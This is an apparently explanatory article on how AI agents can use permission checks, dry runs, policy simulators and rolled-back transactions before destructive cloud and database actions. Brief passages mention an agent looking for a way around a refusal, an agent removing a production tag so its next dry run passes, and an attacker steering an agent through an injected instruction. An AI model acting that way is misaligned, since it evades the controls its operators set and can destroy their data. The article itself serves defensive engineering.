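# Preflight permission checks and dry runs for AI agents

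## What can be learned about an action before it runs

A preflight check is a query that a program sends before it acts, to learn whether a system would permit the action or what the action would change. Administrators run these checks by hand and in scripts. AI agents now issue many of the same commands, so they have the same reason to check. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an agent as a system that combines a large language model with tools, credentials and an objective, and then chooses which actions to take. The harness is the software between the model and the real systems that passes on the model's tool calls and can block them.

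A program presents a credential, such as a password, an access key or a token, to establish on whose behalf it acts. The system matches the credential to a principal, which is a user, a role or a service account (an account for software rather than a person). The principal's permissions determine what the request can do. Some agents have their own principal, while others use their user's, in which case the system treats the agent's actions as the user's.

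Preflight checks include permission checks, dry runs and previews. A permission check determines only whether a given principal may perform a given action on a given resource. In an example from Google Cloud's *Test permissions for custom user interfaces*, the caller names a project and two permissions, to view the project and to delete it, and the reply lists whichever of the two the caller holds. A dry run is the real request with an instruction to process it up to some stage and change nothing. A preview is a computed list of the changes an operation would make. One example is the plan produced by Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for building cloud infrastructure from configuration files. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the tool reads the current state of existing objects, compares the configuration with it, and proposes the changes that would make the two match. A separate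 command, `apply`, carries them out.

### Why an agent has to ask

Someone who set up an account usually has a fair idea of what it can do, but an agent starts with a credential that someone else issued, perhaps for another job. Parkinson and colleagues point out that in common deployments the agent's authority is fixed when the credential is issued and is invisible to the planner, the component that picks the next action. The token in the agent's configuration is typically just a string, and the policies that determine what it permits are stored on the server.

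A credential's name and the task it was supplied for are poor guides to what it can do. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to the code-hosting site GitHub, whose user has supplied an older type of access token with the scope "repo". The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one repository. The token gives it access to about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. They also cite a vendor's survey of several clouds in which identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. If that figure is anywhere near typical, nobody has watched a credential do most of what it can do.

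Permissions can also lead to other permissions. In Kubernetes, which runs software across a cluster of machines in units called pods, an administrator can let someone create pods in one namespace, a partition of the cluster. Kubernetes' *Authorization* warns that this person may be able to mount any secret stored in the namespace, or run a pod under a more powerful service account and act with that account's rights. So a preflight check could correctly report that a principal may not list secrets in a namespace when the principal still has a way to read them.

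A principal's effective permissions are what it can do once every applicable policy has been combined, and a permission check is an attempt to find out whether one particular action is among them. Parkinson and colleagues use a wider notion that covers everything an agent can cause to happen through any credential or tool server it can reach, which one query about one principal can't establish. But such a query is easy to make. Google Cloud doesn't require callers to have any role to test permissions, and Kubernetes has a single command, `kubectl auth can-i`, that prints yes or no.

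### Three questions

Before a destructive command, an agent or the person responsible for it would like to know:

1. Do these credentials permit the action?
2. What would the action change?
3. Is that change what the user wanted?

Preflight checks address only the first two, because a request doesn't include its purpose. *How IAM works*, which describes the access-control service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), lists what a request contains: the action, the resource, the principal, data about the environment such as the network address and the time, and data about the resource such as its tags. An administrator can write a policy that protects everything with a certain tag, and this will stop some mistakes, but no policy can check what the request is for.

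Suppose a user asks an agent to remove the old disk of a test database, and the agent picks the wrong one of two disks with similar names. A permission check correctly returns "allowed" and a preview correctly lists one disk for deletion, but the user still loses the wrong disk. The preview names the disk, so it might well have prevented this, but only if someone who knew which disk the user wanted removed had checked the name.

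UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on agent systems, draws much the same boundary, between policy and approval. Policy covers whether an actor may request an effect, while approval covers whether a human has accepted that exact effect. Each has its own test, so an agent can hold every permission it needs and still lack approval. The slides also limit an approval to one exact effect on one exact state of the system, "never a goal", so approving "clean up the storage" would not approve any particular deletion.

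### One deletion, stage by stage

A storage volume on AWS is a virtual disk that a virtual machine (an "instance") attaches and uses as a drive. The sample deletion request in AWS's *DeleteVolume* documentation contains only the action's name, the volume's identifier and the authentication parameters. The request then goes through several stages.

Authentication comes first. AWS matches the credentials to a principal it trusts, and if there is no match the request goes no further. (In Kubernetes the caller gets the HTTP error 401.)

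AWS next decides whether to authorize the request. It gathers the facts about the request into a "request context" and evaluates the applicable policies against it. A policy may contain conditions, which make permission depend on facts such as a tag on the volume, the date, or the caller's network address. If no policy allows the action, AWS denies it.

Validation then checks whether the request is valid for the resource's current state. The volume must exist and be in the state AWS calls "available", meaning no instance has it attached. A principal with full permissions on the volume will still get an error while it is attached to an instance.

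The order of authorization and validation affects what a caller can learn from a refusal. Google's *Authorization checks*, a design rule for programming interfaces, requires services to check authorization before they validate anything, so that outsiders cannot find out which resources exist by trying names. The prescribed error message states that permission is denied on the resource "(or it might not exist)". A caller who receives it can't tell whether the request was otherwise valid, or even whether the resource exists. Kubernetes adds a stage called admission between authorization and validation, in which the server's own modules or outside services may alter or reject the request. Unlike the authorization modules, they have access to the contents of the object.

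Then the deletion runs. AWS returns `true` if the request succeeds, though the volume can stay in the state "deleting" for several minutes.

The later effects are the part that people care about. Once the deletion is complete, according to AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS volume*, the data is gone and no instance can attach the volume. There may be side effects too, changes beyond the one the caller requested: a nightly job that expects to attach this disk will fail tonight. (A check can have side effects of its own, if some component acts on it as though it were real.)

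The harm from mistakenly deleting a volume depends on the account's backups and settings, which don't appear in the request. If someone took a snapshot, a stored copy, the owner can rebuild the volume from it and loses only the data written afterwards. AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (November 2025) announced that an account can also set a retention period for deleted volumes and recover any of them within it, with tags, permissions and encryption status intact. Equally privileged principals in two accounts could therefore send the same request and get the same reply, even though the deletion can be reversed in one account and permanently destroys a database in the other.

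### Where each check stops

Preflight checks differ mainly in how far along this path they go, which is hard to tell from their names. The AWS deletion request accepts a `DryRun` parameter, which AWS describes as checking whether the caller has the required permissions without making the request. It returns an error code either way, `DryRunOperation` if the caller has the permissions and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. Going by that description, an authorized request to delete a volume that a production machine is using would pass.

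*KEP-576* (2018), the design document for Kubernetes' dry run, specifies that a request to create, update or delete something is processed as normal, including admission and validation, except that the server does not store the result. AIP.dev, which publishes design rules for programming interfaces, has a similar rule for "validate only" requests. They must go through the same permission checks and other validation as a live request, and must fail if the service determines that the live request would fail.

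A policy simulator is further from running the action than any of these, since it evaluates access policies against a hypothetical request. The AWS simulator described in *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* sends no real request to any service and returns only whether each action is allowed or denied.

| Kind of check | Example | Where it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
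| Policy simulator | AWS's IAM policy simulator | Imitates authorization and sends no request | Live values of conditions; every later stage |
| Permission check | `testIamPermissions` (Google Cloud); `kubectl auth can-i` (Kubernetes) | Authorization | Admission, where it exists; validation; what would change |
| Dry run, permissions only | `DryRun` on a volume deletion (AWS) | Authorization | Whether the volume is still attached; what would change |
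| Dry run with validation | A "validate only" request (AIP.dev) | Validation | Execution and later effects |
| Dry run with admission and validation | Server-side dry run (Kubernetes) | Just before storage | Execution and later effects |
| Preview | `terraform plan` (HashiCorp) | Before any request for a change | Whether the credentials permit the changes; later effects |

The Terraform preview fits the table a little awkwardly because Terraform reads, compares and proposes changes without following the path of a real request. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* explains that planning makes no changes to real objects, and none of the steps it lists checks whether the credentials allow the writes. A plan can therefore correctly show what would change even if the principal has no permission to change anything. Most of the other methods in the table check permission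 but don't show what would change. The Kubernetes dry run comes nearest to doing both, since it returns either the errors a real request would have met or the object that would have resulted.

None of the checks in the table shows an action's later effects. For example, to find out whether a deleted volume could be recovered, an agent has to think of looking up the snapshots and retention rules itself, using separate requests.

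### Errors in two directions

A permission check can be wrong in either direction, and the two mistakes have very different costs.

If a permission check returns "allowed" when the principal lacks the permission, the agent sends the real request, the server runs its own authorization, and the call fails. Usually this does no further harm. It is worse when the call is one of several steps. For example, an agent might detach a volume from a running machine and then discover that it isn't allowed to delete the volume, so the machine has lost its disk for nothing. It is worse still when a system relies on the check itself to block unauthorized actions, because a wrong "allowed" can then let them through. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for the permission check on its notebook servers, warns that the operation "may 'fail open' without warning" and is meant for building interfaces and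 command-line tools, not for authorization. An interface that wrongly shows a button does little harm as long as the server still refuses the request.

There is no such safeguard against a false "denied", where the check reports that the principal lacks a permission it actually has, and the real request would succeed. The agent may give up on a legitimate task or ask its user for access it already has. More seriously, it may assume, with apparent good reason, that a command to delete a volume will fail, run it to confirm the denial or see the exact error message, and delete the volume.

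Permission checks can easily produce false denials. According to the same Google Cloud page, a query about a resource that does not exist returns an empty set of permissions instead of a "not found" error. An agent that misspells a resource's name in the check therefore gets the same result as a principal with no rights, and that result does not apply to a command that spells the name correctly. With AWS's policy simulator, the tester has to supply most of the values that conditions depend on, and a wrong network address can produce a denial that the live system would never issue. Outside its web console, the simulator also does not fetch the policy attached to the resource, so it does not count permissions granted by that policy unless the tester supplies it.

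The server's authorization check will stop an agent that trusts a wrong "allowed", but it won't stop one that trusts a wrong "denied" and sends the request on the assumption that it's harmless. This difference holds however often agents make that assumption, which experiments would have to measure.

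## Cloud policy simulators

When AWS's policy simulator gives a wrong answer, it is usually because the simulation lacks a policy or fact that the live system has. The effect of a missing policy on the answer depends on how AWS combines policies.

### How AWS combines policies

An AWS policy is a document made up of statements. Each statement allows or denies certain actions on certain resources, sometimes under conditions. Four types of policy decide most requests:

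- An identity policy grants permissions to the user, group or role that carries it.
- A resource policy belongs to a resource, such as a storage bucket, and sets out who may do what with it.
- A permissions boundary sets the maximum permissions that one user or role can have.
- A service control policy (SCP) sets a maximum for all the users and roles in an account, or in many accounts of the same organization.

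According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, the permissions from identity policies and resource policies add up, while boundaries and SCPs cut the total down. One applicable "Deny" in any policy overrides every "Allow". For a principal and a resource in the same account, this gives a short formula:

```
allowed = (not D) and S and B and (I or R)
```

D is true if any applicable statement denies the action. I is true if an identity policy allows it, and R is true if a resource policy does. S is true if the SCPs allow the action or the principal has no SCPs, and B is true if the boundary allows it or the principal has no boundary. AWS calls a refusal an explicit deny when D is true, and an implicit deny when D is false but the formula is still false because a necessary "Allow" is missing.

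AWS's *How Amazon enforcement code logic evaluates requests to allow or deny access* sets out most of the exceptions. A resource policy that names a user directly takes effect even if the user's boundary doesn't allow the action, though an explicit "Deny" in the boundary would still block it. In an example in AWS's *SimulateCustomPolicy*, a user called Mateo has an identity policy and a boundary that allow only actions in AWS's access-control service, but a bucket policy lets him write to a bucket. The simulator correctly returns "allowed" for the write, and in the same response correctly reports that the boundary does not allow it.

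Roles are more complicated because software that assumes a role receives temporary credentials and acts as a role session, not as the role itself. If a resource policy names the session, the grant bypasses the boundary, as Mateo's did, but if it names the role, the boundary still applies. Whoever starts the session can also pass in a session policy, which further limits the session's permissions. These details matter more for agents than for human administrators because many agents get their credentials by assuming a role.

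Organizations can also have resource control policies (RCPs), which limit access to the resources in an account in the way that SCPs limit its principals. With C for the RCPs, T for the session policy, and R split according to whether the resource policy names the user or session directly or names the role, the formula becomes:

```
allowed = (not D) and S and C
          and (R_direct or ((I or R_role) and B and T))
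```

This still doesn't cover encryption keys or the trust policies that state who may assume a role. For both, the resource's own policy must explicitly allow access, so an identity policy alone isn't enough.

### Running a simulation

The simulator has two main operations. `SimulatePrincipalPolicy` starts from the policies of an existing user, group or role. `SimulateCustomPolicy` evaluates policies that the caller supplies as text, which is useful for testing a draft. An agent checking its own role would use `SimulatePrincipalPolicy`.

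AWS's *SimulatePrincipalPolicy* requires only a principal and at least one action. The caller can add resources, the text of one resource policy, extra identity policies, a different permissions boundary, and a list of attached policies to ignore. If the caller names no resource, the simulation covers all resources, so a policy that grants deletion in only one bucket could easily fail, even though it would let the principal delete a file in that bucket.

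Conditions depend on facts called context keys. AWS's *How to simulate policies* describes how the caller first retrieves a list of the context keys in the policies, then runs the simulation with a value for each. The simulator fills in a few itself, such as the principal's account, user name and organization. The caller must supply the rest, including the region, the network address, whether the user signed in with a second factor, and any tags on the resource.

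The simulator pairs each action with each resource and evaluates every pair. A result contains:

- the decision, which is `allowed`, `explicitDeny` or `implicitDeny`
- the matched statements, which are the policy statements behind the decision, with their line and column numbers
- the missing context values, which are keys that a policy needed and the caller didn't supply
- whether the permissions boundary allows the action, if the simulation includes one.

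In an AWS example, a user named Jill has a standard read-only policy for a storage bucket. The tester adds a second policy, for the simulation only, that lets her write to the bucket. The simulator reports that reading is allowed, with a matched statement in the read-only policy, and that writing is allowed because of the added policy. For deleting, it returns `implicitDeny` with no matched statement, since neither policy mentions deletion.

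An implicit deny can be hard to diagnose because the simulator may not list a matching statement. In Classmethod's *I Tried Out "PolicyExclusionList," a New Feature of IAM Policy Simulator* (2026), the tester gave a user a policy that allowed reading objects, then blocked reading with both an explicit "Deny" and a permissions boundary that didn't allow it. The simulator returned `explicitDeny` and identified the denying policy. When the tester excluded that policy, the simulator returned `implicitDeny` with an empty list of matched statements, and the reason appeared only in a separate field for the boundary. Excluding the boundary as well produced `allowed`. An agent that read only the first result might have told its user about the denying policy but not the boundary.

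### An example: deleting objects by tag

Suppose an agent cleans up old files in S3, AWS's storage service, which keeps files ("objects") in containers called buckets. The agent runs under a role called `cleanup-agent`, whose identity policy has one statement:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:DeleteObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-reports/*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
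      "s3:ExistingObjectTag/environment": "staging"
    }
  }
}
```

The role may delete an object from the bucket `example-reports` only if the object's `environment` tag has the value `staging`. The bucket is in the same account and has its own policy, left over from a migration years ago, which allows `cleanup-agent` to delete anything in the bucket. The role has no boundary or session policy, and the account isn't part of an organization.

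The agent is considering the file `q3.csv`, whose `environment` tag is `production`. It runs a check, using the flags that AWS's *simulate-principal-policy* lists for the command line:

```
aws iam simulate-principal-policy \
  --policy-source-arn arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/cleanup-agent \
  --action-names s3:DeleteObject \
  --resource-arns arn:aws:s3:::example-reports/q3.csv
```

This command contains no tag value. The agent could add one with `--context-entries`. Going by AWS's documentation, the answers would be as follows.

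| Tag value supplied | Simulator's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | `implicitDeny`, with the tag key listed as missing | The simulator has no value to test the condition against |
| `production` | `implicitDeny`, with no key missing | The value fails the condition |
| `staging` | `allowed` | The value satisfies the condition |

The simulator doesn't fetch the bucket policy for a command-line caller, so all three checks leave it out, but the live system has it. For `q3.csv`, I is false and R is true, so a real deletion request would succeed. The agent that looked up and supplied the correct tag gets a false "denied", which is the more dangerous error. The agent that supplied the wrong tag gets the right answer by accident.

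If the old statement had been a "Deny", a check on a file that really was tagged `staging` would return `allowed`, but S3 would refuse the deletion.

The first two rows of the table have the same decision, but only the `production` row shows that the identity policy doesn't allow the deletion. In the row with no value, the simulator hasn't tested the condition against anything, so the result is best read as "unknown". A harness that looks only at the decision field will treat the two alike, so it should check the list of missing values before it passes on a denial.

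The simulator also can't detect that `staging` is the wrong value for this file, because it uses whatever value the caller supplies and doesn't require the file to exist. If an agent wrongly believes it is working in a staging environment, it will supply `staging`, and the result will appear to confirm its belief. To avoid this, the agent or its harness has to read the file's tag with a separate request and supply that value to the simulator.

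The example also assumes that S3 supplies an object's existing tags when it evaluates a deletion. Services don't support every condition key for every action, and S3 may well not support this one for `DeleteObject`. In that case the condition would fail on every live request, whatever the tag, and the identity policy would never allow a deletion. The simulator could still return `allowed` for `staging`. AWS acknowledges a similar gap in how the simulator evaluates identity and resource policies, where it does not work out which services support a given global key. Anyone writing a rule like this for an agent should test it on a disposable object.

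### The update of July 2026

Older descriptions of the simulator are now misleading in several places. AWS released an update on July 30, 2026, according to both Classmethod and Akaike (2026), in *IAM Policy Simulator has migrated to the IAM console with added features*. The simulator is now part of the console for IAM, AWS's access-control service, and AWS no longer maintains the simulator's former website.

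More importantly, the simulator now evaluates SCPs together with their conditions, according to the current documentation. An older AWS help page, *How do I use the IAM policy simulator to test IAM policies*, says the simulator can't test SCPs "with any conditions" or simulate access across accounts. Akaike tested the handling of conditions with an SCP that denies every action outside the Tokyo region. Reading an object returned `explicitDeny` with the region set to `us-east-1` and `allowed` with it set to Tokyo. The test also needed a general "Allow" at each level of the simulated organization, because an SCP level without one implicitly denies everything.

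SCP conditions are still awkward for an agent. For security reasons, the simulator doesn't show which context keys an SCP uses. If a key appears only in an SCP and the caller leaves it out, the response contains a decision but doesn't list the key as missing. The rule from the S3 example, to distrust a denial that comes with missing values, therefore fails here. A careful harness would always supply the usual request facts, such as the region and network address, even when the simulator doesn't list them. This works through the command line or the API, but in the console a tester can't set a value for a key that appears only in an SCP.

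Three other points are easy to get wrong, partly because sources disagree.

**Resource policies when the principal is a role.** According to the API reference for both operations, simulation of resource-based policies "isn't supported for IAM roles". But Akaike ran such a simulation on two roles and got sensible results. Both roles had permission to read a bucket in another account, and the bucket's policy named only one of them. The simulator returned `allowed` for that role and `implicitDeny` for the other, with a separate decision for the resource policy each time. AWS has also extended the simulated caller field, which previously accepted only a user, to accept a group or role.

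Relying on this would still be unwise, because AWS doesn't promise that the results are right and Akaike's test covered only access between accounts. Within one account, the outcome can depend on whether the resource policy names the role or the session, and the simulator does not accept an assumed role as the caller. So the agent in the S3 example has no supported way to include the bucket policy in the simulation, even if it has the policy's text. Its best option is to read the bucket policy separately and look for statements that could apply to the role.

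**Access across accounts.** The API and command line can simulate access across accounts, but the console can't. For this access, the principal's own policies and the resource's policy must both allow the action, so "I or R" in the formula becomes "I and R". In an AWS example, a bucket policy allows a user from another account to write, but the user's identity policy and permissions boundary don't. The simulator returns `implicitDeny` with a breakdown by policy type.

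For an accurate result, the caller has to state which account owns the resource. An S3 bucket's identifier doesn't include an account number, so if the caller leaves out the owner, the simulator assumes the bucket belongs to the caller's account and applies the more permissive same-account rule. Akaike points out that the console has no field for the owner, so a simulation there on another account's bucket can succeed when the real request would fail.

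The simulator does not support resource control policies (RCPs). If a caller asks it to exclude an RCP from the simulation, it ignores the instruction without returning an error, so the caller might think that it normally evaluates RCPs.

### What the simulator leaves out

From its current documentation, the simulator omits:

- resource control policies
- the resource's own policy, unless the caller supplies it (the console can fetch it for storage buckets, two messaging services and archive vaults)
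- any second resource policy on the same resource
- session policies, since `SimulateCustomPolicy` does not accept policies meant to narrow temporary credentials, and neither operation accepts an assumed role as the caller
- policies on VPC endpoints, the private connections between a customer's network and AWS services
- some effects of role chaining, in which one role is used to assume another
- real values for most context keys
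- the response of the service itself, including any error about the state of the resource.

RCPs, session policies and endpoint policies can only reduce what a principal can do, so leaving them out can make the simulator report "allowed" for a request the server will deny. Resource policies can also grant access, so leaving one out can produce a false "denied". Wrong or missing context values can cause either error. For a destructive action, the resource policy is therefore the most worrying omission.

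A sensible way to limit an agent is to start its session under an existing role and use a session policy to narrow its permissions to the task. If the agent then simulates the role, the result describes the role's permissions, which may be much wider than its own. The agent could plan steps that its session doesn't allow and find out only halfway through carrying them out.

AWS recommends testing policies against the live environment after simulating them. This is reasonable for an administrator with a test account, but an agent about to delete a production file can only run that test by deleting the file, unless the service offers some form of dry run.

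### Permission to run the check

An agent also needs permission to use the simulator. According to AWS's *Permissions for using the policy simulator*, an agent on the command line needs `iam:SimulatePrincipalPolicy`, plus `iam:GetContextKeysForPrincipalPolicy` to list the context keys first. For policies supplied as text, the equivalents are `iam:SimulateCustomPolicy` and `iam:GetContextKeysForCustomPolicy`. The console requires far more permissions because it has to list the account's identities and read their policies. A console simulation that starts from an existing identity requires 19, not counting those for resource policies.

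These permissions are enough to run the simulation but not to gather good inputs for it. In the S3 example, the agent would also need permission to read the object's tags, and `s3:GetBucketPolicy` to read the bucket's policy. Without them, the agent can still run the check, but the result will be less reliable.

Access to the simulator reveals other principals' permissions. An agent that can simulate any role in the account can find out which one is able to delete the backups. That would help an attacker who has taken over the agent through a malicious instruction in a web page or file, or an agent looking for a way around a refusal. AWS nonetheless offers a sample policy that grants simulation rights over every identity. Current guidance is to restrict access, and an administrator can limit the permission to particular users or roles. An agent that needs to check only its own permissions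 should be able to simulate only its own role.

If the agent lacks permission to run the simulation, the request fails with an access error. A program could easily misinterpret that error as a denial of the action it was checking, so the harness should report "unknown" instead of "denied".

### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud splits the work among separate tools, and its "Policy Simulator" does something quite different from AWS's.

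The simplest tool is `testIamPermissions`, which checks only the caller's own permissions. The service identifies the caller from the credentials on the request, so an agent can use whatever credentials it has and doesn't need to name a principal. With AWS's simulator, the agent has to name the role for its session, and the two may not have the same rights. The reply from `testIamPermissions` doesn't include reasons, and Google Cloud warns in its documentation for model resources that it can list permissions the caller lacks or omit ones the caller has.

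Policy Troubleshooter reports whether a principal can use a permission on a resource and how each relevant policy contributes to that result. The caller names the principal, resource and permission. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot IAM permissions*, the tool examines allow policies, deny policies, and principal access boundary policies, which limit the resources a principal can reach. Unlike the AWS simulator, it looks up the policies on the resource automatically.

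It can do so only for policies that the person or program running it may view. A 2024 version of Google Cloud's documentation warns that a caller without access to every relevant policy and custom role might not be able to tell whether the principal has access. For a full view, Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot policies* recommends the Security Reviewer role on the whole organization. Few administrators would want to give that role to a coding agent. A harness could run the query under a separate account and pass only the result to the agent, so that the agent can't read everyone's policies.

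Google's Policy Simulator is for people who are about to change a policy. According to Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies*, it retrieves the organization's access logs for the last 90 days, replays the recorded access attempts under both the current and proposed policies, and reports the differences. An administrator who plans to remove a role from a user can see whether any of the user's recorded activity depended on that role.

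With replays of real activity, unlike AWS's method, nobody has to think of the right actions to test. But the results cover only what someone tried to do during the replay period, so they may miss what a yearly job or an agent that started yesterday needs. The replay can also be out of date. For deny policies, Google Cloud normally ends the replay period one day before the simulation, but the gap can be as long as ten days. An empty list of differences means that the change wouldn't have affected any recorded access, which could be almost no information for a new agent.

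Google Cloud's *Test role changes with Policy Simulator* also recommends that the person running the simulator be able to read the policies of every supported resource above or below the one in question, if those policies might affect the user's access.

Microsoft Azure's management API can list the caller's permissions on a resource, which makes it closer to `testIamPermissions` than to either simulator. It returns patterns of included and excluded actions, often with wildcards, so the agent or harness has to work out whether they allow a particular action. The "Check access" page in Azure's web portal lists the roles that apply to another principal at a given resource. Both tools describe existing roles and do not evaluate proposed changes.

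The tools differ most in whether they test the credentials that an agent is actually using.

| Tool | Whose access it evaluates | Tests the caller's live credentials | Tests a hypothetical policy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SimulatePrincipalPolicy` (AWS) | A named user, group or role | No | Yes, by adding or excluding policies |
| `SimulateCustomPolicy` (AWS) | Whoever the supplied policies would apply to | No | Yes |
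| `testIamPermissions` (Google Cloud) | The caller | Yes | No |
| Policy Troubleshooter (Google Cloud) | A named principal | No, but it uses current policies | No |
| Policy Simulator (Google Cloud) | Principals in the access logs | No | Yes |
| Permission list (Azure) | The caller | Yes | No |

An agent about to act usually needs the third column, as it would with Kubernetes' access reviews. The hypothetical tools are more useful earlier, to whoever defines the agent's role. An administrator could run the S3 example through AWS's simulator before the agent starts, with time to read the bucket policy and notice the forgotten statement. The agent has less time and probably fewer permissions, and AWS's simulator can't test its session at all. To test its session, the agent has to send the real request with a dry-run flag, if the service accepts one.

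## Dry-run flags on single requests

Many operations of Amazon EC2, the AWS service that provides virtual machines and their disks, accept the `DryRun` parameter. A request with this parameter goes to the live service under the agent's own credentials. According to AWS's *Identity-based policies for Amazon EC2*, EC2 then checks authorization but does not complete the operation.

### A request and its two replies

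To find out whether it may delete a volume, an agent adds one line to the deletion request:

```
https://ec2.amazonaws.com/?Action=DeleteVolume
&VolumeId=vol-1234567890abcdef0
&DryRun=true
&AUTHPARAMS
```

On the command line, the equivalent is `aws ec2 delete-volume` with the volume's identifier and `--dry-run`. If the agent has the permission, the reply looks like this, in the layout given in AWS's *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API*:

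```xml
<Response>
  <Errors>
    <Error>
      <Code>DryRunOperation</Code>
      <Message>Request would have succeeded, but DryRun flag is set.</Message>
    </Error>
  </Errors>
  <RequestID>...</RequestID>
</Response>
```

If it doesn't, the code and message are different:

```xml
<Response>
  <Errors>
    <Error>
      <Code>UnauthorizedOperation</Code>
      <Message>You are not authorized to perform this operation. ...</Message>
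    </Error>
  </Errors>
  <RequestID>...</RequestID>
</Response>
```

A refusal also includes an encoded message with the details, which the caller can decode through a separate AWS action. In an example on the AWS help site re:Post, the decoded message showed that a user couldn't launch a machine because they lacked `iam:PassRole`, the permission to give the new machine a role.

Both replies are errors, so they are easy to misread. A developer who posted on Qiita did a dry run from a Python program, which stopped with an exception whose last line stated that the request would have succeeded. Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun"* (2026) tested the flag on Kinesis, AWS's service for streams of data records, and got exit code 254 from the command-line tool whether the role had the permission or not. An agent that has the permission but sees the word "ERROR" and a nonzero exit code could reasonably,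 but wrongly, conclude that it lacks it.

The sample code in AWS's *Managing Amazon EC2 instances* handles this correctly. It catches the exception, continues only if the text contains `DryRunOperation`, and then sends the real request with an error handler of its own, since that request can still fail. A harness could sort the outcomes of an EC2 dry run as follows:

- `DryRunOperation` means the principal has the permission.
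- `UnauthorizedOperation` means it doesn't.
- Any other error, such as expired credentials or too many requests, means "unknown".
- A normal success reply means that the service ignored the flag or never received it, and the action has probably happened.

### What the live service adds

The simulator requires the caller to supply tags, network addresses and sometimes whole policies. In a dry run, the service takes all of this from the live request. The session's restrictions also apply, so an agent running under a narrowed session gets a result for that session rather than for the wider role.

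An example policy from AWS lets users terminate machines except those tagged `environment=production`. If an agent mistook a production machine for a staging one and gave the simulator the wrong tag, the simulator would accept it, as in the S3 example. In a dry run, EC2 checks the machine's actual tag and returns `UnauthorizedOperation`. But AWS warns that users who can edit tags can get around such a policy, and an agent that removed the tag would pass its next dry run.

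A real request also shows which permissions the action needs. AWS's *Granting required permissions for Amazon EC2 resources* explains that these depend on the parameters. For instance, launching a machine in a particular subnet requires permission for the subnet. Attaching a volume requires permission for both the volume and the machine. Someone who simulates only the obvious action can easily miss the other permissions it needs.

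The result can go out of date. AWS recommends waiting five minutes after a policy change before testing it, because changes take time to spread. A dry run in that interval may test the old policy, while the real request meets the new one. (The delay isn't always that long: Classmethod's first successful dry run came 32 seconds after the tester had finished creating the roles.)

### What an EC2 dry run leaves open

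An AWS request that passes a dry run can still fail when it is sent for real. AWS's list of error codes says `DryRunOperation` means that the user has the required permissions, "so the request would have succeeded", but the same list contains many errors that a fully authorized request can get. `VolumeInUse` means that the volume is still attached to a machine, and `DependencyViolation` means that other resources depend on the one the caller wants to delete. `VcpuLimitExceeded` means that the account has reached its quota of virtual processors, and `InsufficientInstanceCapacity` means that AWS has too little free hardware. AWS describes `DryRun` as checking only permissions, including for machine launches.

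In practice, a dry run sometimes checks more than permissions. AWS's *Amazon EMR cluster error* recommends a dry run of a launch to find out whether a data-centre zone offers a given type of machine. That advice would be useless if EC2 checked only permissions, so EC2 probably validates at least some launch parameters. But AWS doesn't guarantee this in general, and an agent shouldn't infer from a passed dry run that its parameters are valid, that it is within its quota, or that nothing depends on the resource. It can look up some of these facts with read-only requests. Free capacity is harder to confirm because it can disappear between the check and the launch.

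The narrow scope is useful when a deletion takes several steps. An agent that has to detach a volume before deleting it can dry-run the deletion while the volume is still attached. Going by AWS's description, the agent will learn, before it disturbs the running machine, whether it has permission to delete the volume. A check that also tested the volume's state would stop at `VolumeInUse` and might never report on the permission.

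### Other meanings of "dry run"

Outside EC2, the same words can describe very different checks.

| Method | What happens | Reply if nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `DryRun` (EC2) | The service checks permissions | An error, `DryRunOperation` |
| `DryRun` (AWS's key service, Kinesis) | The service checks permissions and parameters | An error, `DryRunOperationException` |
| Dry run (BigQuery) | The service validates a query and estimates how much data it would process | A normal response with a number of bytes |
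| `-WhatIf` (PowerShell) | The command prints a description and skips the change | A line of text |
| Transaction with rollback (PostgreSQL) | The database makes the change and then undoes it | A row count |

The flag's checks vary even within AWS. On Kinesis it also checks that the stream exists, and Classmethod found that it rejected a record one byte over the size limit and passed one exactly at the limit. It does not check permissions for the encryption key that some streams need, so a write can pass the dry run and then fail because the caller lacks access to the key. For AWS Outposts, which puts AWS hardware in a customer's own building, AWS's *dryRun* describes a check for enough capacity to make a planned change of machine types. Alibaba Cloud also uses the code `DryRunOperation`, which its list of error codes, *错误码*, defines as meaning that the request has passed validation.

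BigQuery is Google Cloud's service for querying large tables. Google Cloud's *Dry run query* uses the dry-run flag to validate a query's structure and estimate how many bytes it would scan. The estimate is useful mainly because the amount of data can determine the price. In an example from Edureka's *How to perform a dry run of a query*, the estimate is 10,918 bytes, "assuming the tables are not modified". For a query that deletes rows, such an estimate would give some idea of the cost but not of how many rows would be deleted.

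PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, has a `-WhatIf` option. In Microsoft's example, `Remove-Item` with this option shows that it would remove a document, without removing it. PowerShell still checks the form of the arguments. When Microsoft (2015) tried to stop processes using a wildcard as the process number, the command rejected it even with `-WhatIf`, because a process number has to be an integer. But PowerShell describes the change without attempting it, so the description is weak evidence that the system would allow the change.

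PowerShell can't work out the effects of an arbitrary script, so authors add support for `-WhatIf` to their own functions, as Marquette explains in *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess*. Once they declare it in a function's header, built-in commands inside the function, such as `Remove-Item`, normally respect the option. A call to an outside program doesn't, unless the author has put a test around it. A function run with `-WhatIf` can therefore describe one deletion without performing it and still carry out another through an outside program.

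### Rehearsing a deletion in a transaction

A database transaction groups statements so that they all take effect or none do. `COMMIT` makes the changes permanent and `ROLLBACK` discards them, so a program can actually run a deletion, look at the result and undo it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear old rows from a table of login sessions and expects to lose about 5,000. The agent runs this in PostgreSQL, a widely used database:

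```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM sessions WHERE last_seen < '2026-07-01';
SELECT count(*) FROM sessions;
ROLLBACK;
```

PostgreSQL returns `DELETE 48210` for the second line and 312 for the third. The agent has permission to delete, but the command would remove nearly ten times as many rows as the user expected and almost empty the table. Perhaps `last_seen` holds the time of the first login instead of the latest activity. The rollback restores the rows, and the agent can ask its user about the difference.

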